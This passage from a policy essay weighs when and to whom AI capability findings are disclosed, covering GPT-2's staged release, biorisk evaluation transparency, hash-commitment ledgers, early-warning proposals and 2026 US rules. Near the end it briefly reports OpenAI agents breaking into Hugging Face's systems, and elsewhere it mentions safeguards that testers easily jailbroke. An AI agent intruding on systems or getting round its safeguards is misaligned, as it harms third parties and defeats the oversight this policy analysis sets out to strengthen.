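OpenAI thought the experiment had worked, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company considered both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating. Developers at Hugging Face and at the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington had copied the approach for two similar models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, also credits the approach with starting conversations about publication norms across several fields.

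According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was courting publicity and making its work harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even if this model was not especially risky. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not.

Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark looking back on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, admits that people who forecast AI risks have "a poor record" of judging when they will arrive, on what scale and how severely. Willison adds that training a model of GPT-2's class now costs about $20. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release still has supporters but also describes a case where it failed.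 In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

### When awareness is the defence

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made the most developed argument against OpenAI's decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it. A deceptive technology, however, loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop did far less harm because everyone had heard of it.

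The Gradient also published a reply to Zhang. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argues that the comparison understates the change because fake media has never been so easy to produce and people have never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Even if Zhang is right, his argument mostly supports announcing the main finding, which OpenAI did on the first day. He thought releasing code spreads awareness further, because artists and hobbyists use it to build things the public sees, while only specialists read research blogs. That seems to be a real but modest benefit. His distinction also means that early publication of findings about software flaws and biology needs other support. An ordinary user who hears of a flaw in an operating system can do little until a patch arrives, and someone who hears that a virus could become more transmissible can do even less.

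A headline can also spread the capability itself. Microsoft described a voice-cloning system, VALL-E 2, but declined to release it. In *Import AI 377*, Clark expected someone to use the capability soon anyway, because showing that something can be done sometimes spreads it more than the original research does. This is a reason for caution about early headlines, but it also means that withholding the details achieves less once the headline is out.

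### Errors that outsiders can find

Zhang's essay offers a small example of how open data helps people correct mistakes. He complained that OpenAI had hand-picked an impressive unicorn story and that the model's unselected output was much worse. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, pointed out that Zhang had looked at the wrong page of samples, and Zhang published a correction saying the raw output was much closer to the chosen examples than he had thought. Radford could settle the matter quickly because OpenAI had published the raw samples.

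The Brown students had more trouble because they could not tell whether they had filtered their training data as OpenAI had. OpenAI never published its criteria, and the students tried repeatedly to contact its researchers without success. Their model got similar scores on most tests, but no one could say what caused the remaining differences. They released their own dataset, OpenWebText, and by April 2023 people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, as Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports.

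Biological risk is a more serious test of the argument. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the research institute Epoch AI examined what eight companies had published about their tests for biological risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that the most common tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer marks. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

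| Company | Models | Benchmarks | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 |

Epoch considered benchmarks the only tests whose results readers could clearly interpret, because people can usually look at sample questions. The companies often described their other tests in too little detail for outsiders to know what they measured. By that standard, up to 60% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 20% of Google DeepMind's had results that outsiders could not clearly interpret. These shares would be higher if some of the benchmarks were also private.

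Those shares are a poor way to rank the companies by openness. Anthropic has the largest share of unclear tests, yet it reported the most tests and gave more detail about each one. Meta reported testing for such risks but said almost nothing about how. Epoch found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological-risk tests.

Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be a fivefold improvement. That would be 125%, so either scores could exceed 100% or no one could reach the threshold. Readers could not tell which because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Publishing the maximum score would not help anyone make a pathogen. Epoch accepted that fear of information hazards explains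 some omissions, but thought it unlikely "to be the full story".

Epoch found a probable error in Anthropic's system card. The card described the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, as saturated, meaning that models had little room left to improve. The best model at the time scored 43.8%, above the experts' average of 22.1% but far below a perfect score. Epoch could spot the error because the test's designers had published their methods and scores, whereas a similar error in the bioweapon trial would have gone unnoticed.

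This is good evidence that outside checking catches mistakes, but the easiest tests to check are not the most useful. Two of the three most common public benchmarks were already saturated. A low benchmark score is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Trials with human participants test this more directly, but companies described them the most vaguely. Epoch still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter protections, because nobody could rule out the danger. These figures also cover system cards from several model generations ago.

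Inviting outsiders does not fully solve the problem if the company chooses them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that auditors in a staged release might fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets access. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2. Those partners published some worrying results, but no one can know which critics OpenAI would have turned down.

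### Defenders outside the chosen circle

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that language models were the best tool for detecting text written by similar models, so withholding GPT-2 also hindered people trying to detect its output. OpenAI's own results partly support this argument. Detectors became more accurate when trained on text from larger models, and OpenAI gave detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November.

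Since May 2019, OpenAI had been publishing large sets of sample text from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the full model, so researchers could train a detector without having the model. OpenAI's best detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, well below the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought a working system would need. Releasing the full model gave defenders some extra help, but less than advocates of full release suggested.

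The Paraphrase Project, which left most DNA makers uninformed until July 2024, is a better example for advocates of early publication. An announcement in October 2023 would have alerted those companies, but also potential attackers, before any patch existed. The objection to delay is strongest for the months after the first patch, when a partial fix existed but these companies had not heard of it. A wider private warning would have solved that without a public announcement, although the organisers would first have needed to know whom to warn.

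### Evidence for lawmakers

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI asked governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities more systematically, and Clark still supported that recommendation five years later. A commenter discussing *GPT2, Five Years On* argued that a good base of facts seems necessary for a sensible debate, though it does not guarantee one.

Officials can respond to a headline alone, as they did to the toxic-molecule paper, but they cannot tell from a headline how serious a risk is. Press coverage presented GPT-2 as a model "too dangerous to release", and by June 2019 OpenAI was testifying to Congress about synthetic media. A legislature that passed a law that spring would have acted on a forecast of misuse that OpenAI's monitoring did not support that year. Clark warns that governments rarely give back powers, so a premature law would be hard to reverse.

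Few legislators could check a laboratory's methods themselves. They need someone independent to do it, and a government institute with confidential access might be enough. The stronger argument for publication is that if a minister defends a law with secret evidence, voters and opposition parties cannot judge whether the evidence supports it.

### Schneier's complaint about Project Glasswing

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a short post of 8 June 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to unproven claims about Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws (Schneier, 2026). He called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He wrote that the press had uncritically repeated the claim that Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, so that people now took it as common knowledge, and that it was "just not true". He also thought there was "something fishy"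 about Anthropic's figures, which showed many reported flaws and very few patches. His main objection was that the company would not release the details and expected people to trust it.

Mint (2026) had raised a similar concern in April. Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and it stood to gain from a reputation for brilliance. After covering the first $100 million of costs, it planned to charge participants five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor. Mint still found the warning credible, partly because Apple, the Linux Foundation and Google had joined. Google competes with Anthropic but, as a large investor in the company, also stands to gain from its success. The participants' decision to join is some evidence that the model is useful, though Anthropic made joining easier by covering the initial costs.

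Epoch worried that companies might understate biological danger to avoid extra safety work, while Schneier suspected Anthropic of overstating a capability it wanted to sell. One company can have both incentives, so without the data an outsider does not know whether to adjust its claims up or down.

Secrecy also weakens the critic's case. Chris Drake, a reader, commented under Schneier's post that Schneier lacked the same data and so could not yet say that the claim about Mythos was untrue. Drake was right, since the post gives no comparison between models. Schneier's complaint about the missing details is much better founded than his verdict on Mythos.

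### Hash commitments

Publishing everything that Schneier wanted would have exposed flaws that nobody had repaired. A *hash commitment* offers a partial way round this by letting someone prove later what they had written down earlier. It has four steps:

1. The finder writes out the finding in full.
2. They run the text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and publish the fingerprint.
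3. When it is safe to do so, they publish the text.
4. Anyone can run the text through the same function and compare the results.

Suppose a company finds a flaw in a part of a program called GATE. It uses a toy hash function that starts at zero. For each letter, in order, the function multiplies the running total by 31, adds the letter's position in the alphabet, and keeps the remainder after division by 1,009.

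- G: 0 × 31 + 7 = 7
- A: 7 × 31 + 1 = 218
- T: 218 × 31 + 20 = 6,778, which leaves 724
- E: 724 × 31 + 5 = 22,449, which leaves 251

The company publishes 251 in May. In August, after the repair, it publishes the word GATE, and anyone can redo the sum. If the company falsely claimed to have known in May about a flaw in another part called GAME, the sum would be 34, which doesn't match the number it published.

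This toy function has only 1,009 possible results, so the company could easily cheat by finding another word that also gives 251. SHA-3-512, a standard hash function, has 2⁵¹² possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. An outsider with a list of the program's parts could also learn the secret in May by hashing every name until one gave 251. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing, then revealing both later.

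### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic uses hash commitments for the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the public ledger of Anthropic (2026) had 7,349 entries, each of them the SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. Anthropic reveals more about each finding as it goes through disclosure:

- before the software's maintainer hears of the flaw, only the hash and a commitment date;
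- once Anthropic has sent the report, its status, the date of discovery and ratings of its severity;
- when the disclosure window closes, the project, the type of flaw and an identifier.

If a published text matches its hash, the text existed when the hash was published and nobody has changed it since. Anthropic therefore cannot quietly rewrite a report to make a minor flaw look major, or later claim to have found something that another team reported first. The match does not show that the finding is true or serious, because a false report also matches its own hash.

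Evidence that the findings are real has to come from other people. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them to be real, but Anthropic engaged those firms, and the hashes don't test their judgement. Maintainers are more independent. Outside experts can also examine the code and the fix for flaws that are already public, in projects such as FreeBSD, wolfSSL and LibreOffice.

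Anthropic takes each commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore rely only on the date when someone independent saved a copy of the ledger.

A dishonest user of hash commitments could also publish hashes of a thousand contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger makes this difficult because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date and gets a visible label, so outsiders can count the claims the company has dropped. They cannot do the same for possible findings that never reached the ledger. The models had produced 37,966 possible findings by November, about five times the number of entries.

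The ledger therefore addresses only part of Schneier's complaint. As disclosure windows close, he can use it to check whether particular flaws were real and whether Anthropic described them honestly, but not to compare Mythos with other companies' models. It covers only Claude models, and the overall counts combine Mythos with the other Claude models.

A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle do more, because this cryptographic method can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. A finder might prove that they have an input that crashes a certain program while keeping the input secret. Others would then know the flaw was real before anyone had repaired it, but they would also know which program to attack. The method needs a statement exact enough for a computer to check, and "this model would help a novice make a virus" is far too vague. For such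 findings, a company could at least publish a hash of its scoring rules and thresholds before it runs a test. It could not then move the threshold after seeing the result, although readers would still have to wait to learn whether the threshold made sense.

### A ladder of disclosure

With a hash, researchers must still decide how much to publish and when. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level ladder for making these decisions.

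| Level | What happens to the material |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Everyone gets the code, the overall results, the test procedure and whatever data the law allows |
| L1, public with redactions | Researchers remove hazardous prompts, model weights or attack details, and record why |
| L2, controlled access | Vetted outsiders get the sensitive material so that they can repeat or attack the work |
| L3, delayed release | The public learns now that the material exists and why it is secret, and gets it once the risk has fallen |

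The ladder is meant to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of using the capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how to synthesise the drug. By that standard, Anthropic could have published the range of scores in its bioweapon trial and shown the detailed scoring guide only to vetted reviewers. Researchers can also use several levels at once. The *Science* paper on redesigned toxins combined a redacted public text with controlled access through IBBIS, and OpenAI combined a delayed release of GPT-2 with early access for partners.

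Navaie would have a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert approve each restriction. They would sign a form describing who might misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of the harm, ways to reduce it, which level applies, and when or under what condition to reconsider. A public log would list the signatories and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new.

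These rules require a written justification for secrecy but not for publication. The US biosecurity board's 2011 advice on the H5N1 papers would not have met them because it set no date or condition for reconsideration. Zhang's 2019 proposal was stricter, in that he would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a specific date for release, not just for a review. Navaie also lets a company's internal safety team replace the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer.

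Navaie supports the need for such rules with a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' aims compatible with human values. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie alone scored the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even then, most such claims would go unchecked, but the pilot does not test whether the ladder would change this. The public log could also cause harm, because an adversary could use a list of what researchers have decided to hide, sorted by type, to work out where to look.

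## The case for telling governments and trusted groups first

A finder can tell the people able to act on a finding as early as possible (*t*₂) and tell the public later (*t*₃). Supporters of this approach agree that publication is irreversible, but they also recognise that defenders stay exposed if nobody warns them. They want a trusted body to receive findings and pass each one to whoever can act on it.

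Governments can act on an early warning in ways that a company cannot. Officials with security clearance can compare a model's answers about weapons with classified knowledge of what works. Governments can also tighten export controls, alert their allies and press DNA suppliers to improve their screening. A permanent office would also know whom to warn, which the organisers of the Paraphrase Project had to work out as they went along.

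### The 2024 early-warning proposal

Joe O'Brien and five co-authors interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the most detailed plan of this kind. They based it on coordinated disclosure in software. Because an AI capability may need a response from many organisations that have never worked together, the plan centres on a clearing house, which they call the coordinator. It would work as follows:

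1. A finder discovers a dual-use capability. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to the coordinator, ideally an office of the US government.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk.
4. The lead agency and a working group of other agencies, companies and outside experts check the finding and plan a response.
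5. The defenders act. A developer might restrict access to the model, for example, while infrastructure companies repair their systems.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on cyberattacks and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons. No existing agency is responsible for AI systems that act without human control, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

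Each report would identify the model and give its full test results, the developer's planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. The coordinator would also promise companies that their trade secrets were exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

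The office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would have about 67 reports, so sorting them quickly would matter. Many of the experts interviewed thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report too much or too little. O'Brien and his co-authors want a shared scale for deciding whether to watch a capability or act on it. They note that without one, some people might take a "high" risk to mean about ten expected deaths and others a thousand or more.

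The plan calls for deadlines for developers' reports but does not propose specific ones. As examples, it cites US cybersecurity rules that give companies running critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an attack and federal agencies one hour.

### Two worked examples

In the plan's first example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

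Events in 2026 began in much the same way, except that Anthropic did most of the coordinator's job. It chose the defenders for Project Glasswing, and by 2 June it was expanding access to Claude Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The main finding had been public since April, but most defenders were still waiting for access to the model.

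In the other example, academic researchers test a biological design tool before release and find that it has become much better at designing viruses that might work. A defence laboratory checks the finding by experiment, DNA suppliers improve their screening, and health agencies explore whether the tool can speed up vaccine design. Defenders have to hurry because others may build and openly release a similar tool within six to twelve months.

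*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), the shorter version of the plan, suggested mandatory reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biological design tools typically use far less, so this case would be hard to catch under that rule. The system would depend on voluntary reports or whistleblowers unless Congress set a lower threshold for biology, as the 2023 executive order on AI had done.

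Both examples depend on a period in which adversaries either do not know about the capability or cannot get a system that has it. The plan by O'Brien and his co-authors is designed to protect that period, so it includes no step for telling the public. It sets no deadline for a public statement, such as the 90-day one used for software, and names no event that would trigger one. It presents early publication mainly as a result of researchers lacking a reporting channel they trust. One advantage it lists for putting the coordinator in CISA is that working groups could meet in private.

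### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty that the plan was meant to strengthen. On 2 June 2026, after weeks of argument within the administration, he signed Executive Order 14409, which creates parts of a similar system for cybersecurity. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to models such as Mythos.

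| Part of the 2024 plan | Nearest equivalent in the 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Developers must report dangerous capabilities | Developers may ask the government to assess a model |
| One coordinator for every kind of risk | A clearing house for software flaws |
| Working groups for biology, cyberattacks and other risks | Cybersecurity only |
| Defenders get early warning | Agencies get up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners |
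| No date for telling the public | No date for telling the public |

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to define a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified tests that determine which models qualify. Developers who take part can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that early access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

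An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Federal News Network reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The length of the head start therefore depends more on companies' release schedules than on how long repairs take. Thirty days would have covered the first patch for DNA screening software, but not the months of wider testing that followed.

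Under the order, developers too may never learn what the testers found in the models they give the government. The order lets agencies share assessment results with them only "as appropriate" and sets no time limit for a response, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the 2024 plan, by contrast, the developer is one of the main defenders and hears of a finding at the start.

The new system at least exists, and CISA has begun to use its powers. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that on 10 June CISA ordered civilian agencies to change how they prioritise software flaws, citing the speed at which AI can now find and exploit them. Early warning is supposed to produce this kind of action. But Anthropic had already announced Mythos publicly, so the order isn't evidence that officials needed to hear before everyone else.

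### Three tiers for biological tests

The 2026 order does not cover biology, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has suggested who should see the contents of a biological safety test. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts those contents into three levels. A finder who was unsure would start with the smaller audience and widen it only once confident that this was safe.

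| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as agencies, other developers and known researchers | A full description of how an attack might work, detailed methods and a detailed interpretation of the results |
| 3 | Those responsible for preventing harm from the model | A specific way to make the model give dangerous answers, training data and private test sets |

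Suppose a company tests whether a model helps novices plan work with a virus. Under the tiers, it would tell the public that it ran a controlled trial, how much biology the participants knew, and how they scored with and without the model. It would publish a sample question with the name of the virus removed. Other developers and government scientists could see the full procedure. If the test revealed a prompt that reliably bypassed the model's safeguards, only those with a direct need to know would see that prompt.

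These rules would have prevented the confusion over how Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4's bioweapon trial. The Forum wants public reports to explain how researchers calculated their results in enough detail for readers to assess them, and that would surely include the maximum score. The tiers would be less useful to someone who wanted to repeat the trial, because the Forum would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted networks or keep them private.

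The right tier for some items depends on the result. For example, a report should normally name the model, but if the test shows that an unreleased model has a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, naming it might tell an attacker where to look. The Forum is more willing to have a model named once it is public, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. A company can publish its main findings unless they confirm a specific new threat. It can share details of a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

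Some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and a model without the capability gives attackers little to exploit. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This makes sense for safety, but readers will get the most evidence for reassuring findings and the least for alarming ones. They may also learn to treat a thin report as bad news, which would reveal part of what the researchers meant to hide.

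The tiers also reflect business interests, since the Forum cites both proprietary concerns and misuse as reasons for keeping training data private. Many experts wanted to publish the techniques that testers use to get the best performance from a model, but the Forum put these in tier 2 because there was no consensus. The scheme is voluntary, was drawn up with the companies it covers, and leaves each company to judge its own results.

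### What the law requires

Three laws require developers to tell governments about some risks, although most of their reporting deadlines apply to incidents rather than findings. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply.

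| Rule | What developers must tell the government | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California, SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
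| EU AI Act | That a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, in an initial report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code of practice | A full report on a model's systemic risks | Normally by the time the model goes on the EU market |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

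A dangerous test result would usually not count as an incident under SB 53. The law covers injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A test showing that a company's unreleased model can find thousands of software flaws does not fit any of these categories.

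California's emergency services office might still learn of the result from the summary of internal risks, which only large developers have to send. The public would normally have to wait until the model's release, when SB 53 requires a transparency report. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. If the company never releases the model, the law sets no date for publicly reporting the finding.

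SB 53 also allows developers to redact material from what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York allows redactions on similar grounds. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries sent to California are exempt from public-records requests, though from 2027 the emergency services office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

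In Europe, the full risk report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. Companies that sign the code promise to publish a summary only when, and to the extent, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than voters, who may see only a short summary or none.

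California's requirement that companies explain their redactions is the most useful of these provisions for outsiders. The explanation is close to the written justification for secrecy that Navaie wants, although companies write it without an independent reviewer.

### How government testers decide what to publish

The two best-known government testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as AI safety institutes and rely largely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. Neither is a regulator or has a general duty to publish every result.

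The UK institute has said it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, without revealing which companies had made them. It reported that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology and that all were easy to jailbreak, meaning that users could get round their safeguards.

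Later reports have named models. In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly described their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after Anthropic released it. CAISI published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It needed no agreement with DeepSeek, because anyone could download the models. Testers seem to have the most freedom to publish when the developer doesn't control access to the model, but by then the public already has the capability.

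Under the 2026 order, more American testing will be classified. Assessments may build on CAISI's existing work, but Ropes & Gray (2026) call putting an intelligence agency, the NSA, in the lead "a significant institutional choice". The NSA can bring knowledge of real attacks that a standards body lacks, but it has much less reason to tell outsiders how it reached a conclusion.

### The Fable 5 directive

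Ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government acted on a finding it did not explain. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government cited national security but that its letter gave no specifics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

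The only public explanation at that stage came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic believed that someone had shown the government a jailbreak for Fable. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws in it. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The government had given it only spoken evidence, although the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive.

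If this is right, the finding was clearly dual-use, since defenders ask models to find and fix flaws every day. The government may have known of something more serious, but outsiders could not tell because they had neither the report nor the government's reasoning. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

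The episode also reversed the usual sequence of coordinated disclosure, because the government had the finding and the company received an order before it received a written account of the problem. Keeping a jailbreak secret may be justified while it still works, but there is little reason to withhold the details from the people who could fix it.

### Agencies that may want the flaw for themselves

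An intelligence agency that learns of a software flaw can report it for repair or keep it secret for spying. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built an attack tool, called EternalBlue, to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and a month later criminals used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many users had not installed it.

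US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the value of keeping a security flaw secret against the danger of leaving it open. Kraprayoon and colleagues count this process among the existing parts of an early-warning system. However, agencies that benefit from withholding flaws help make the decisions, most of their deliberations are secret, and agreements with private companies can limit what they disclose. A model that finds thousands of flaws would give the agencies many more of these decisions.

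The objection that an agency may hoard what it is told applies more strongly to individual flaws than to the finding that a model can discover them. The capability is harder to hoard because the developer still has the model and competitors may soon have one like it. A sensible safeguard would be for the developer to report each flaw to the software's maintainer and the agency at the same time, so that the repair does not depend on the agency.

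### Who hears last

Every system of trusted groups leaves someone out. Mondaq points out that the 2026 order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and a company that gets a month's access to a powerful flaw-finding model has an advantage over rivals without it. Officials could favour companies they like or large ones they already know. In October 2026 a memo on the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) page called for independent assessment and published criteria.

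Small organisations may gain little from being told early. The order aims to help state and local governments and infrastructure operators get AI tools for defence, but Biometric Update questions whether they have the staff to run them. A patch that installs automatically helps these defenders more than an early briefing.

Other countries are in a weaker position. The 2024 plan suggests that Washington could pass warnings to close intelligence partners or the Australia Group, but leaves reporting systems outside the United States for later research. The Fable directive shows how abruptly a national decision can affect foreigners. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as America and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal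 hoida*. British citizens lost access even though Britain was a trusted partner whose institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

A similar concern helped change the American biosecurity board's mind about the H5N1 papers in 2012. Supporters of telling governments first can reply that publishing everything would not make countries equal either, because rich ones can use a finding faster. They still need a rule for when to warn allies and then everyone else.

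### When the confidential report is the only one

A temporary secret can become permanent even if everyone acts in good faith. A company that has told the government can say it has done its duty. Officials may be happy not to press for publication, because it could alarm people, offend the company or reveal how the agency works. Developers that depend on an agency's goodwill, and agencies that depend on developers for voluntary access, both have reasons to avoid a public dispute.

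The laws described above reduce this danger for released models because they require developers to publish something at release. They do much less for findings about models that a company keeps internal. The executive order does even less, since it doesn't require developers or the government to report any assessment publicly, whether immediately or after a delay.

Supporters could repair the 2024 plan without giving up its early warning. The coordinator could publish the main finding on a fixed date, such as 90 days after receiving the report, unless an independent reviewer agreed in writing to an extension. It could keep operational details restricted and publish the number of extensions, so the public knew how many findings officials were still holding back. Defenders would lose some secrecy, but the deadline would give officials a reason to use the time they had asked for.

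## How much of the delay in practice is for safety

All three positions accept some delay on the assumption that it protects someone. In the cases from 2025 and 2026 that outsiders can date, much of the delay had other causes. Defenders needed time for repairs and researchers needed time to finish their work, but contracts, launch schedules, politics, and fear of embarrassment or lawsuits also delayed disclosure. Several of these causes often operate together, and usually only the finder knows how much each contributed.

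An outsider can still make a reasonable guess about whether a delay is for safety. If it continues long after the problem is fixed, or covers material that wouldn't help an attacker, it probably has another cause.

### Repairs and investigations

The clearest case of delaying disclosure to allow time for repairs is Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced what the model could do and gave more than 40 organisations access to it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months and said the security industry needed to know that. Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws, but it did not need to hide what the model could do in order to protect those details.

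The Paraphrase team withheld its main finding for months after the patches had reached the whole industry, so the time needed for patching explains only part of the delay.

Some time passes before there is anything to disclose. A laboratory trial of novices takes months, for example, and investigating an incident takes time too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The research organisations Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study how the agents had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the visit was meant to last two days but took six, because the investigators returned twice to settle questions about earlier drafts. They could not query the model involved,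 and the incident was so large that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Needing time to study a finding is a fair reason to delay a full account, but not a short one. In this case, the public knew about the breach while the investigators were still working. Study time is also the easiest cause of delay to prolong, because researchers can always run another test.

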